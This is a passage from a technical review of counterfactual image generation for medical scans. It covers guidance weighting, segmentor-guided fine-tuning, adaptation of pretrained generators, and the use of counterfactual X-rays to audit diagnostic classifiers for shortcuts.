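Fine-tuning did not improve the score for age in the brain scans, but most of the other gains are large. However, these scores come from the same predictors that supplied the training loss. Xing and colleagues used outside classifiers, which give better evidence that some of the gain is real. With fine-tuning, the autoencoder's rate of flipping effusion rose from at most 44% to at least 63%.

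The constraint applies to F, which measures how well the model fits real scans with their real parents. It doesn't limit how strange a scan may look after the parents change, or how much patient-specific detail it loses. The generator can therefore satisfy both the predictor and the constraint with an unrealistic counterfactual, which may explain the poor realism in Xing and colleagues' comparison. They added a separate penalty on reconstruction error when they fine-tuned their autoencoder, but its KID for effusion was still 12.82.

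### Attribute amplification

Fine-tuning can also strengthen attributes that the intervention should have left unchanged. Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues identified this problem in 2024 and named it attribute amplification.

The trade-off arises because the loss treats every attribute as certain. Suppose a user changes a patient's sex and leaves a faint effusion in place, to which the predictor assigns a probability of 70%. If the loss also includes the effusion, with a target probability of exactly 1, the generator can reduce the loss by enlarging the effusion, although the user did not ask for that.

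Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues replaced these hard labels with soft ones, which record how clearly an attribute shows in the original scan. In the example, the target would be 0.7 instead of 1, so a larger effusion would no longer reduce the loss.

Soft labels helped in one of the two tests that *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* reports on MIMIC-CXR. Intervening on sex raised the AUC for an attribute that should have stayed the same by 9.0 points with hard labels and 5.7 with soft ones (a perfect AUC is 100). The AUC for sex itself rose by almost the same amount, 7.4 points with hard labels and 7.3 with soft ones. When the intervention was on effusion, the unwanted rise was 5.1 points with hard labels and 5.0 with soft ones.

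### How guidance strengthens every attribute

The changes that diffusion models make to an image are often too weak. Researchers can strengthen them without fine-tuning by using classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the causal parents on each generation step.

The method starts from a modified distribution over noisy images. If xₜ is the noisy image and ω is the guidance weight, then

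p_ω(xₜ | pa) ∝ p(xₜ) × p(pa | xₜ)^ω.

A weight of 1 gives the ordinary conditional distribution. A larger weight favours images from which one could more confidently read off the parents. To turn this into a generation step, take logarithms and differentiate with respect to the image. By Bayes' rule,

∇log p(pa | xₜ) = ∇log p(xₜ | pa) − ∇log p(xₜ),

and therefore

∇log p_ω(xₜ | pa) = ∇log p(xₜ) + ω × [∇log p(xₜ | pa) − ∇log p(xₜ)].

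Each gradient gives the direction in which to alter the image to make it more probable. The network's noise estimate n points in the opposite direction, up to a factor that depends only on t. The same formula therefore holds for the noise estimates:

n_ω = n(∅) + ω × [n(pa′) − n(∅)]

Here n(∅) is the estimate without any parents. One network can supply both estimates because researchers hide all the parents from it in some training cases. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* hides them in half the cases instead of the more common 20%, because this made changes easier to undo in its tests on portraits.

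The trouble is that pa′ contains all the parents, including those that the user did not change. Suppose there are only two, sex s and effusion e, and that they are independent given the noisy image. Then

p(s, e | xₜ)^ω = p(s | xₜ)^ω × p(e | xₜ)^ω,

so the weight applies to the effusion as much as to the sex.

Suppose a user changes the sex of a patient who has an effusion. Two candidate images are identical except that one shows a faint effusion, recognisable with a probability of 0.6, and the other shows a large one, recognisable with a probability of 0.9. Without guidance, the effusion term favours the second image by a factor of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. With a guidance weight of 3, the factor is 1.5³ ≈ 3.4. Guidance therefore tends to enlarge the effusion, even though the user asked only to change the sex.

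*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* gives a clear example of this error in a mammogram. When the researchers changed breast density under strong guidance, more of the circular markers that staff place on the skin appeared in the image. Density has no effect on these markers, but their presence was one of the attributes given to the network.

### Separate weights for separate attributes

The remedy in that paper is to divide the parents into two groups. The affected group contains the attribute that the user sets and its descendants in the causal graph, and the invariant group contains the rest. Each group has its own weight:

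n_ω = n(∅) + ω_aff × [n(pa′_aff) − n(∅)] + ω_inv × [n(pa′_inv) − n(∅)]

The network computes n(pa′_aff) from the affected attributes alone, with zeros in place of the others, and handles the invariant group the same way. In the example, weights of 3 for sex and 1.2 for effusion would reduce the preference for the larger effusion from 3.4 to 1.5^1.2 ≈ 1.6.

The method needs no new objective for the generator, but it does need a network that receives each attribute in a separate block of its input, and it runs that network three times per step instead of twice. The network is trained on inputs with either all the parents or none, but the method also gives it inputs with only some of them. The paper found no systematic faults from this mismatch, but warns that it could matter more with many groups or larger weights.

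The test used 1,500 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The table compares a guidance weight of 3 for everything with a weight of 3 for the affected group and 1.2 for the invariant group. AUC changes are in points, relative to the same model without guidance. The last column shows the LPIPS distance after reversing the intervention.

| Attribute set | Guidance | Sex | Race | Effusion | Distance after undoing |
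|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Standard | +7.5 | +17.3 | +10.7 | 0.305 |
| Sex | Factored | +7.6 | −1.1 | +0.6 | 0.276 |
| Race | Standard | +4.7 | +24.7 | +9.0 | 0.292 |
| Race | Factored | −1.1 | +27.3 | +1.3 | 0.249 |
| Effusion | Standard | +5.3 | +15.5 | +17.8 | 0.287 |
| Effusion | Factored | +0.6 | +1.0 | +18.8 | 0.216 |

When the researchers changed sex, standard guidance raised the AUC for sex by 7.5 points and for effusion by 10.7. Factored guidance raised them by 7.6 and 0.6. In their summary, the researchers describe 10.7 and 0.6 as averages over the unchanged attributes, but their full results show that these figures are for effusion alone. With race included, the averages are 14.0 points for standard guidance and about zero for factored guidance, so factored guidance has a larger advantage than the summary suggests.

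Factored guidance did at least as well on the requested attribute in all three tests, and its changes were easier to undo. It still preserved identity less well than using no guidance, where the distance after undoing a change was between 0.19 and 0.20 for all three attributes.

Two newer variants of guidance, CFG++ and APG, also amplified unchanged attributes, and separate weights reduced the problem in both. On portraits, semantic abduction, which preserves identity by carrying a fixed code for the person through generation, made a change of expression easier to undo than standard guidance did. But at a weight of 3, it still strengthened the person's apparent sex by 3.0 points, the same amount as standard guidance.

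### When the groups are not independent

The two-weight formula follows from the modified distribution only if the groups are independent given the noisy image:

p(pa | xₜ) = p(pa_aff | xₜ) × p(pa_inv | xₜ)

This is a demanding assumption. At the start of generation, xₜ is almost pure noise and contains hardly any information about the patient, so the two groups must be independent in the population as a whole. Age and effusion are not, since older patients have more effusions. In the MIMIC-CXR test, sex, race and effusion were treated as independent. The reported correlations are weak (0.12 between race and sex, and −0.15 between race and effusion).

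The recommended approach in factored guidance is to put closely related attributes in the same group. This keeps the formula valid, but attributes in a group share a weight, so factored guidance offers no protection if the user wants to change one of them and preserve another.

Their other datasets suggest that separate weights may interfere with each other when attributes are correlated. In portraits, being young and being male had a correlation of −0.33. With the weight for a change of age group held at 2.5, raising the weight for the other attributes from 1.0 to 2.5 cut the AUC for the requested age group from 85.1 to 68.5. In mammograms, where density and skin markers had a correlation of only −0.04, the same increase lowered the AUC for density only from 96.7 to 96.4. Other differences between portraits and mammograms could have contributed to this contrast.

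Too low a weight for the invariant group weakens attributes that should stay the same. When the researchers changed a person's age group, using a weight of 3 for the intervened group and 1.2 for the invariant group, the AUC for the person's sex fell by 5.7 points.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Some conflict between the scores is unavoidable, since a correct change may be impossible to undo exactly. Larger changes also leave less of the original scan to use when undoing them. When Xing and colleagues changed two, three or four attributes at once with RadCF, each attribute still changed about as reliably, but the distance between the original scan and the one recovered by undoing the changes rose from 0.055 to 0.069. These are limits on what reversibility can measure, but they do not mean that a scan must look less real to show the requested change.

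Most of the rest of the trade-off seems to come from current methods. Factored guidance is the strongest evidence, because it uses the same trained network as standard guidance and changes only how that network generates the image. It produced an equally clear effusion with less loss of identity, so a clear effusion does not require all the loss seen under standard guidance. It also improved realism on portraits, with an FID of 19.6 compared with 21.3 under standard guidance for a change of expression at a weight of 3.

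The amount of training data also matters. Xing and colleagues trained RadCF from scratch on different fractions of the NIH collection and tested each version on 1,000 X-rays.

| Share of training data | View as requested | View undone | Sex as requested | Sex undone | Effusion as requested | KID × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68.4% | 0.036 | 56.2% | 0.033 | 52.3% | 2.17 |
| 10% | 96.4% | 0.112 | 86.8% | 0.077 | 73.5% | 2.34 |
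| 100% | 99.8% | 0.104 | 95.2% | 0.061 | 63.3% | 0.40 |

When the amount of data rose from 5% to 10%, the model became much better at making changes but much worse at undoing them, which looks like a trade-off. When it rose from 10% to 100%, the model got better at both making and undoing changes to view and sex, and its images became far more realistic.

Effusion is the exception, because the model produced the requested status less often when trained on all the data than when trained on a tenth of it. With more data, the model may learn to generate effusions as they really appear, including faint ones that a classifier misses. It could also rely more on traces of the old status in the inferred noise. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations. No generator in Xing and colleagues' comparison combined a high success rate for effusion with good realism, so the trade-off remains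 unsolved in practice for this small, variable finding, even if it is not inherent.

Some of the trade-off also comes from aiming for the highest classifier score. In the MIMIC-CXR tests, the effusion classifier had an AUC of 93.8 on real X-rays. When the researchers changed effusion, the AUC was 80.8 without guidance and 99.6 with factored guidance at a weight of 3. Effusion was therefore harder to detect in the unguided images than in real X-rays, and easier to detect in those guided at a weight of 3. A weight of 1.7 gave an AUC of 93.5, almost the same as for real X-rays.

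The unchanged attributes need the same comparison. The classifier for race had an AUC of 86.4 on real X-rays but only 75.6 on unguided X-rays in which the researchers had changed sex. Strong standard guidance raised the AUC too far, to 92.9, and factored guidance left it too low, at 74.5. An attribute can therefore score the same as in the unguided model without having been preserved. The researchers chose the guidance weights by trial. Choosing weights that bring each attribute's AUC close to its value on real scans would avoid rewarding exaggeration, but it could not show that the change was right for a particular patient.

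## Segmentations, regional volumes and pretrained generators

A classifier that steers a generator outputs one prediction for the whole image, regardless of where the change is. This matters little when a user changes a patient's sex, which affects most of a chest X-ray, but it matters a great deal when the user wants to enlarge only the left lung.

*Segmentor-guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis* (Xia, Sinclair and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in the hierarchical autoencoder of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues. The usual predictor for fine-tuning it on lung area is a regressor, which takes the whole X-ray and outputs one number. The regressor can predict the area without measuring the lung. If people with large left lungs also tend to have darker X-rays, brightness helps to predict the area, and the generator can raise the estimate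 by darkening the heart.

### Measuring an area instead of guessing it

Xia and colleagues replaced the regressor with a segmentor, a network that estimates which structure each pixel belongs to.

1. Segment every training scan and record the area of each structure. These areas become parents of the image.
2. Set a new area for one structure and generate the counterfactual.
3. Run a frozen segmentor on the counterfactual. It gives each pixel (i, j) a probability mᵢⱼ of belonging to the structure, and the estimated area is Σ mᵢⱼ.
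4. Compare this area with the requested one, and adjust the autoencoder to reduce the difference.

The area is a sum of probabilities rather than a count of labelled pixels, so it changes smoothly with the image, and training can backpropagate the error through the segmentor to the autoencoder. Suppose three pixels at the edge of the lung have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, for a total area of 2.0. If the requested area is 2.5, the generator can make the third pixel look more like lung. Darkening the heart would not help unless the segmentor mistook the heart for lung. After training, the user sets a single number and doesn't need the segmentor.

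Xia and colleagues tested the method on PadChest, a public collection of chest X-rays, and on CT images that show a coronary artery straightened out and cut lengthwise. For the artery, the parents were the areas of the lumen (the channel that carries the blood), calcified plaque and non-calcified plaque. The table shows the average error in the area they set, as a percentage for the X-rays and in square millimetres for the artery.

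| Area set | No fine-tuning | Regressor | Segmentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left lung | 16.1% | 13.4% | 10.0% |
| Right lung | 16.9% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Heart | 14.2% | 11.8% | 8.5% |
| Non-calcified plaque | 17.27 | 14.63 | 10.33 |
| Calcified plaque | 20.96 | 13.88 | 8.14 |
| Lumen | 14.84 | 12.66 | 9.68 |

A separately trained segmentor measured these areas, which makes the test less circular. But the reference outlines for PadChest came from an existing segmentation program, so both segmentors may have learned that program's mistakes.

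The artery scans give the clearest evidence that fine-tuning with a regressor changes structures an edit should leave alone. When the researchers set the area of non-calcified plaque, the lumen should have stayed the same. Fine-tuning with the regressor made the plaque more accurate but raised the lumen's error from 5.75 to 12.59, while the segmentor raised it to 6.32. On the X-rays, the two methods preserved the other areas about equally well. When the left lung changed, for example, the error in the right lung was 2.2% with the regressor and 2.1% with the segmentor. The unwanted effects on the X-rays showed up in maps of the changed pixels, because brightness can change without altering any area.

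### Choosing where the plaque grows

A total area does not specify where the change should happen. A user who adds 20 square millimetres of plaque may get it at either end of the artery. Xia, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Spatially Localized Image Synthesis*, therefore divide the artery into a proximal, a middle and a distal region and measure each structure separately in each. If Rₖ is the set of pixels in region k, the estimated area there is

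aₖ = Σ mᵢⱼ over the pixels (i, j) in Rₖ,

and the training loss adds up the differences between aₖ and the requested area over the three regions. The same segmentor serves for all of them, since the method only has to ignore the pixels outside the region it is measuring.

The user can set nine areas, one for each of three structures in each of three regions. The positional method had a smaller error than a regressor trained on the same regional areas for all nine, but the improvement ranged from 1% for calcified plaque in the middle region to 71% for the lumen in the distal region. It was also more accurate for the same structure in the other two regions in 17 of 18 comparisons. In the example images, using the regressor to add 20 square millimetres of calcified plaque to the middle or distal region also changed the proximal region, whereas the segmentor largely confined the change to the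 requested region.

Both studies treat the areas as independent, so requesting more plaque leaves the lumen unchanged, even though plaque can narrow an artery. This is the same deterministic rule, which is right only for a user who wants to hold the lumen fixed. A model of disease progression would need an arrow from plaque to lumen.

### From a diagnosis to a new brain outline

Sometimes the user knows which diagnosis to change but not how much the volume of each brain region should change with it. In *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2025) use a causal graph to calculate the regional volumes, then a diffusion model to generate the scan. They call the system the Probabilistic Causal Graph Model.

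In the graph, age, sex and diagnosis affect the volume of each brain region. Each volume has its own normalising flow, a learned equation that replaces the hand-written one in the ventricle example. Abduction, action and prediction then give the counterfactual volume, as in that example.

The next step turns the new volume into a new outline. The cortex lies between white matter on the inside and cerebrospinal fluid on the outside. Li and colleagues wanted to model small changes at the outer border, so their method adjusts the region there rather than on all sides. A segmentation program estimates the probabilities of cortex and fluid for each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) near that border. To remove 300 voxels from the region, the method relabels the 300 cortical border voxels that most resemble fluid. To add 300, it relabels the fluid voxels that most resemble cortex.

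Finally, the diffusion model generates the new brain scan. It starts from a partly noised version of the original scan, made by running generation backwards, and receives the new diagnosis and outlines. The outlines pass through a ControlNet, an added network that feeds spatial information into a diffusion model at each step.

Li and colleagues tested the system on a study of alcohol use disorder with 222 patients and 199 controls. In the real scans, five of six cortical regions, all but the occipital lobe, differed significantly between the groups. They then generated counterfactual scans of each control with the disorder and each patient without it. The same five regions differed between the two counterfactual groups, and between the real controls and their counterfactual versions. With a version of the model that received the diagnosis but no outlines, none of the five differed significantly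 between the real controls and their counterfactual versions.

The comparison shows that the outlines help the generator draw changes too subtle to see. It is not independent evidence about alcohol, because Li and colleagues had trained the graph on other participants in the same study. The graph had already learned how the groups differed, and the image model only had to reproduce those differences. Matching group averages is also weak evidence that each person's brain changed correctly.

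Predictions of ageing can be tested on individuals, because the same people can return for later scans. The diffusion model without outlines generated images of each person at an older age, and the ventricles in these images were compared with those in the later scans. The average correlation was 0.59, against 0.38 and 0.31 for two other generators.

The brain scans generated from random noise looked realistic. Three experts, each with over 20 years' experience, were right only 46% of the time when they tried to tell them from real scans. But these generated scans did not depict any particular person, so the result does not measure the realism of the counterfactuals.

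### Adapting a generator to another hospital

Segmentations help with local changes, but they don't solve the shortage of labelled scans. A hospital with a few thousand X-rays could start from a generator trained elsewhere. Xing and colleagues call this specialisation and distinguish three ways the pretrained generator may not fit the new task.

| Mismatch | Example | What the researchers train |
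|---|---|---|
| Structural | The generator has no input for effusion | New inputs for the parents and a small update to the flow |
| Acquisition | The new hospital uses other scanners or image processing | The same parts, plus the encoder and decoder |
| Measurement | The generator takes text instead of recorded attributes | New inputs in place of the text encoder, and a small update to the image generator |

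The small update is a low-rank adaptation. The researchers keep a weight matrix W fixed and use W + BA, where only the narrow matrices B and A are trained. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank of 32 means training 2 × 32 × 1,000 = 64,000 weights instead of a million. In RadCF, the updates add 24 million weights, about 3% of the number in the flow.

A short calculation explains why structural and acquisition mismatches need different remedies. Let pₛ be the distribution of images that the old generator produces and pₜ the distribution at the new hospital. Averaged over the new hospital's patients, the distance between them for given parents is

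E[KL(pₜ(x | pa) ‖ pₛ(x))] = I(x; pa) + KL(pₜ(x) ‖ pₛ(x)).

The first term on the right is the information that the parents carry about the image at the new hospital. A generator that doesn't take the parents as inputs cannot supply this information, no matter how many scans it was trained on. The second term measures how different the two hospitals' images are overall, and is small if the old generator was trained on similar scans. The formula follows from adding and subtracting log pₜ(x) inside the average.

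The experiments support this division of labour. Xing and colleagues took a generator trained on 223,414 CheXpert X-rays and adapted it to the NIH collection. With the encoder and decoder fixed, X-rays regenerated with no attributes changed had an LPIPS distance of 0.092 from the originals. Training the encoder and decoder too cut this to 0.015, while retraining the whole flow without them did not help (0.106). When they adapted the generator to CheXpert itself, where the scanners were the same, training the encoder and decoder made little difference (0.024 and 0.025).

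The next table compares the adapted generator, including its encoder and decoder, with RadCF trained from scratch. The full training set had 100,000 X-rays.

| Share of data | Training | View as requested | Sex as requested | Effusion as requested | View undone (LPIPS) | KID × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Adapted | 92.2% | 67.6% | 55.8% | 0.087 | 3.38 |
| 1% | From scratch | 84.8% | 62.4% | 52.3% | 0.085 | 5.51 |
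| 5% | Adapted | 99.3% | 91.3% | 57.4% | 0.077 | 1.39 |
| 5% | From scratch | 68.4% | 56.2% | 52.3% | 0.036 | 2.17 |
| 10% | Adapted | 99.2% | 80.5% | 42.9% | 0.068 | 0.73 |
| 10% | From scratch | 96.4% | 86.8% | 73.5% | 0.112 | 2.34 |
| 100% | Adapted | 99.5% | 86.7% | 56.1% | 0.051 | 0.64 |
| 100% | From scratch | 99.8% | 95.2% | 63.3% | 0.104 | 0.40 |

With 5,000 X-rays, the adapted generator produced the requested view 99.3% of the time, almost as often as the one trained from scratch on all 100,000. It beat the generator trained from scratch on 5,000 by 31 points, but that gap probably overstates the usual benefit of adaptation. The generator trained from scratch did worse with 5,000 X-rays than with 1,000, which suggests an unlucky training run. With 1,000 and 10,000 X-rays, the gaps were 7 and 3 points.

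From 10% upwards, the generator trained from scratch was better at changing sex and effusion, while the adapted one was easier to reverse. The update's small size does not seem to limit the adapted generator, since on average fewer than 19 of the update's 32 available directions accounted for 95% of its strength. Adaptation therefore makes most sense for a hospital with a few thousand labelled scans or fewer, or for a user who cares more about keeping the image true to the patient than about making a strong change.

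### Removing a device from a Brazilian X-ray

Adaptation can also add a parent that the original generator never had. Xing and colleagues adapted the CheXpert generator to BRAX, a collection from a Brazilian institution, and added an input for support devices (the tubes, wires and implants that often appear in chest X-rays). A user could then remove a device from an X-ray or add one.

The generated X-rays showed the requested device status 72.9% of the time. In the published examples, the devices disappeared and the patient's anatomy stayed in place. After the change was undone, the LPIPS distance from the original was 0.019, similar to the 0.018 measured when no change was made.

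The 72.9% is hard to judge because the classifier that measured it was weak. Its AUC was 0.743 on real back-to-front X-rays, which made up 70% of the collection. When the authors changed sex, age or effusion and left the device alone, the classifier's prediction matched the original device status in only 73% to 79% of cases. The generator's true figure may therefore be higher. But the authors had discarded about a quarter of the frontal X-rays because a device classifier's predictions for them were uncertain, so the remaining devices were probably easier to recognise.

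### Prompts, masks and attribute values

*Causal-Adapter* shows two problems with using text to control a pretrained generator. First, a small change in wording can make an edit fail. In portrait edits, "old" failed where "aged" worked, and the reverse happened when the description of the original picture changed. Second, text has no natural way to express a quantity such as ventricular volume. In the paper's brain scans, strengthening the guidance did not change the ventricles gradually.

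The paper's remedy keeps the text-to-image model frozen and replaces the words with numbers. Each attribute yᵢ becomes an artificial word, represented by the vector

vᵢ = cᵢ + gᵢ(yᵢ),

where cᵢ identifies the attribute and gᵢ turns its value into a vector. A slightly larger ventricle thus gives a slightly different word. A trainable copy of half the network, the adapter, uses these words to steer the frozen model, and an extra training loss keeps the words for different attributes apart. On slices from the Alzheimer's study used in the earlier benchmark, the error in ventricular volume was 0.03, compared with 0.04 for the hierarchical autoencoder, and the FID was 9.1 compared with 74.7.

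A mask marks part of an image to control where an edit happens. For *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained a text-guided diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays. They found that an editor without masks, when asked to remove a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), could also remove the chest drain. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a drain, so the two usually appear together.

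RadEdit uses one mask for the region to edit and another for the region to keep. At each step, it combines two noise estimates, n_ω with strong guidance from the text and n(∅) without text:

n = m_edit × n_ω + (1 − m_edit) × n(∅)

Here m_edit is 1 inside the edit region and 0 outside. The text therefore acts only in the edit region, while the surroundings can still adjust to avoid a seam. After each step, the editor restores the original content inside the keep region. Pérez-García and colleagues added oedema to healthy lungs and used a segmentor to outline the lungs in the edited X-rays. These outlines scored 93.9 out of 100 for overlap with the original lung outlines, close to the 95.5 for unedited X-rays. Editing by text alone, with the same method of recovering the noise, scored 80.1.

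Removing a pneumothorax while keeping the drain is useful for testing software, but it takes two interventions, do(pneumothorax = 0) and do(drain = 1), just as removing an effusion while keeping the view did. Doctors would not have inserted a drain without a pneumothorax, so the editor without masks may produce the right image for do(pneumothorax = 0) alone. It would do so only because drains and pneumothorax occurred together in its training data, and it would also remove an unrelated feature that occurred with pneumothorax in that data.

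Xing and colleagues compared these kinds of control by changing effusion in 1,000 NIH X-rays. They prompted SDXL, a text-to-image model, with text alone, and used RadEdit with its masks. They also gave RadEdit's generator explicit attribute inputs, using either the method from *Causal-Adapter* or their own specialisation.

| Generator | User supplies | Effusion as requested | View unchanged | Sex unchanged | Distance after undoing | KID × 100 |
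|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Text | 77.6% | 74.8% | 68.0% | 0.488 | 3.54 |
| RadEdit | Text and mask | 56.6% | 99.5% | 97.2% | 0.107 | 1.08 |
| RadEdit with Causal-Adapter | Attribute values | 53.1% | 97.9% | 97.4% | 0.223 | 1.85 |
| Specialised RadEdit | Attribute values | 68.2% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 0.174 | 1.40 |

Editing with text alone changed effusion most often, but it also seemed to change the patient's sex in about a third of the X-rays. Adding a mask preserved identity and realism best, probably because it limits how much of the image the text can alter. The specialised generator changed effusion more often than the masked one and needed no mask.

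Whether that is worth the loss of identity depends on whether someone can supply the mask. A radiologist or a segmentor can outline an existing effusion to remove it, but to add one, the user has to decide where the fluid would lie. Segmentor-guided fine-tuning avoids this difficulty by using outlines only in training.

A local mask is little use for changing the view or the patient's age, because these affect the whole X-ray. Attribute inputs allow such requests, but the specialised RadEdit produced the requested view in only 60.0% of cases and the requested sex in only 54.7%. *Causal-Adapter* on its original general-purpose model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, did so in 93.9% and 72.9% of cases, but changed effusion in only 49.3%. The choice of pretrained model can therefore matter as much as the method of adapting it.

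### Graphs, hidden causes and the right image

None of this outside information shows which way the causal arrows point. Even exact measurements of plaque and lumen from a segmentor don't show whether one affects the other. *Causal-Adapter* includes an extension that learns the arrows along with the image model, and on the pendulum drawings it recovered more of them than rival methods. Those drawings followed known physical rules and had no unrecorded causes. In patient records, opposite arrows can fit the same data, as in the chain of yes-or-no variables described earlier.

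Better outlines do not remove hidden common causes either. Li and colleagues' graph contains age, sex and diagnosis, but the study whose findings they reproduced also examined drug dependence and hepatitis C. If these are more common among people with alcohol use disorder and also shrink the cortex, the model will attribute some of their effect to alcohol, and its counterfactuals will show the wrong change however precise the outlines are. Xing and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out such causes from images and labels alone, and describe their counterfactuals as relative to the fitted model.

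Even with the right graph and no hidden causes, an image can have the correct area and still be wrong. A left lung can gain 10% in area by extending downwards or by widening, and the segmentor's loss is the same for both. Dividing the lung into regions rules out some of the possible images but still leaves more than one. Pretraining adds more ordinary scans, but these can't be used to choose between models that fit them equally well. RadCF also lacks the guarantee that the optimal-transport flow has under its assumptions, because RadCF's encoder is not invertible.

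## Testing and training diagnostic classifiers with counterfactual scans

A generator can be useful for checking diagnostic software even if nobody can prove that its images are the right counterfactuals. Such software is usually a classifier. It may have learned a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the disease in the training data but isn't a sign of it, such as the view from which an X-ray was taken. Researchers can use the generator to change the cue in a scan while keeping the disease, then see whether the classifier's output changes. They can also add the altered scans to the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the disease.

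### Changing a cause or changing the output

Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual contrastive learning*, divide counterfactual image methods into two groups. One group makes counterfactual scans, without reference to any classifier. The other looks for an image close to the original that would reverse a classifier's decision, known as a counterfactual explanation. If N is the classifier, the two kinds of image are

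- counterfactual scan: x′ = f(pa′, u)
- counterfactual explanation: the image x* closest to x for which N(x*) ≠ N(x).

The counterfactual scan without a disease can differ completely from the smallest change that reverses a classifier's output. Suppose a classifier adds 0.6 to its score if an X-ray has a certain hospital's stamp in the corner and 0.5 if it shows fluid, and predicts an effusion if the total is above 0.55. A patient's X-ray has both, so the total is 1.1. The counterfactual scan without the effusion has no fluid but still has the stamp, because the effusion did not cause the stamp. The total is 0.6, so the classifier still predicts an effusion. The smallest change that reverses the output is to erase the stamp, which covers far fewer pixels than the fluid. The total falls to 0.5 and the classifier predicts no effusion, although all the fluid is still there.

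In this example, the counterfactual scan reveals a false diagnosis, and the explanation shows what caused it. If the classifier relied only on the amount of fluid, the two images would be more alike, but the explanation would remove just enough fluid to cross the threshold.

*Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) argues that making the smallest possible change to an image often produces an implausible one. Many researchers therefore use a generative model to keep the images realistic. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that this explains one opaque model with another. If the generator adds a tumour with a bright rim, the rim may affect the classifier's output, or it may be there only because the generator usually produces tumours with bright rims.

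### An explanation without a generator

Kelly and colleagues' alternative uses only the classifier and real scans. It starts with a scan that the classifier labels healthy and searches for a small change to the scan that switches the label to diseased.

1. Collect training scans that the classifier calls diseased. For each, find a minimal group of pixels that is enough to produce that output when the rest of the scan is blanked out.
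2. Find the diseased scan most similar to the healthy one, and list the brightness values in its group of pixels.
3. Mark a small rectangle in the healthy scan, at the position of that group or wherever the user chooses.
4. Move the brightness of each pixel in the rectangle step by step towards the listed values, checking the classifier's output after each step.
5. If the output does not change, try a larger rectangle. If it does, smooth the edges of the altered area.

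Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 slices of brain MRI and 277 photographs of skin lesions. They counted an attempt as a success only if the output changed and the new image stayed within a set distance of the original. The best version, which used groups of pixels that were also necessary for the original output, succeeded for 85% of the brain slices within an LPIPS distance of 0.25 and for 67% of the skin images within 0.48. At these distances it beat a GAN and a diffusion model. When larger changes were allowed on the skin images, both generators succeeded more often.

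The GAN's images were also much more alike than the originals, which suggests that it had learned one effective pattern and applied it to every scan. An auditor could mistake that pattern for the classifier's main criterion.

The new method still depends on choices made outside the classifier, including the collection of diseased scans, the value used to blank out pixels and the shape of the altered area. The distance limit also favours a method that edits only a small region. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful. They accept that an image may not resemble any real disease, because if a meaningless change makes a classifier detect a tumour, the classifier has a fault worth knowing about.

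An auditor needs a counterfactual scan to test whether a classifier relies on the view or the patient's sex. Both affect most of a chest X-ray, so a small local edit is less suited to the test.

### Testing for a view shortcut

Xing and colleagues tested RadCF's counterfactuals on classifiers trained on data in which they had planted a shortcut. From the NIH X-rays they assembled ten training sets of about 5,000 to 6,000 images, each linking effusion more strongly to the standing, back-to-front view. This reverses the usual clinical link between effusion and lying down. In the least biased set, 17.9% of back-to-front X-rays and 9.9% of front-to-back ones showed an effusion. In the most biased set, the figures were 81.0% and 0.6%.

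They trained effusion classifiers on each set and used an adapted version of RadCF to change the view of every test X-ray. Changing the view does not affect whether a patient has an effusion, so the prediction should ideally stay the same. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% at the lowest level of bias to 47% at the highest. As a control, they also flipped, shifted and recoloured the original X-rays without changing the view. The share of predictions that changed under these edits did not rise with the bias.

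Over the same ten levels, the AUC on real X-rays stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. Xing and colleagues conclude that ordinary accuracy scores can miss a shortcut if the test data share the bias of the training data. That is true in general, but their scores are a poor example. In the most biased training set, the view alone predicts effusion with an AUC of 0.96, so a classifier that relied on the view should have scored about that high on equally biased test X-rays. The lower scores suggest that the test X-rays were less biased, and the fall in AUC as the training bias grew was already a warning. The audit adds the likely reason for the fall, which the AUC alone cannot show.

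### False alarms and missed shortcuts

An audit of this kind tests the classifier and the generator together. Suppose a classifier responds only to fluid, but the generator erases some of the fluid whenever it changes the view. The prediction then changes because there is less fluid, but the auditor wrongly blames the view. When Xing and colleagues changed the view with the version of RadCF trained from scratch, their effusion classifier's output matched the original effusion status in only 72.6% of the new X-rays. Some of the mismatches were classifier errors, but the generator had probably changed some of the effusions.

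Comparing bias levels gives some protection against misleading results caused by the generator. All the classifiers were tested with the same generator, so a fault that affected them equally would raise both the 11% and the 47%, and could not explain the increase. A hospital auditing a single classifier has no such comparison, so if it found that 15% of predictions changed, it could not tell how much of that came from the generator. As a control, the hospital could pass each X-ray through the generator without changing the view and count how many predictions still change.

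Even a perfect counterfactual could change the prediction of a classifier that has no shortcut. Fluid is harder to see when the patient lies down, so a careful radiologist might also miss it in the second image.

The opposite error is to miss a shortcut because the generator did not change the cue that the classifier uses. Suppose the classifier relies on letters that one machine prints in the corner of the image. If the generator moves the shoulder blades but leaves the letters alone, the predictions stay the same and the classifier appears to pass the test. A separate view classifier might still confirm that the view had changed, because it could rely on the shoulder blades.

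Cooke and colleagues audited four existing chest X-ray models by adding one disease at a time to normal X-rays. Adding any one disease changed the models' predictions for the others, which the researchers interpret as evidence that the models use shortcuts. But their image editor often also enlarged the heart, whichever disease they requested, so a model that predicted an enlarged heart after they added a hernia may have been right. They later allowed for this by comparing a model's predictions with how often radiologists had seen the two findings together in the edited X-rays. They also warn that the editor may make changes that a classifier can detect but no human reader can see.

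### Training the shortcut away

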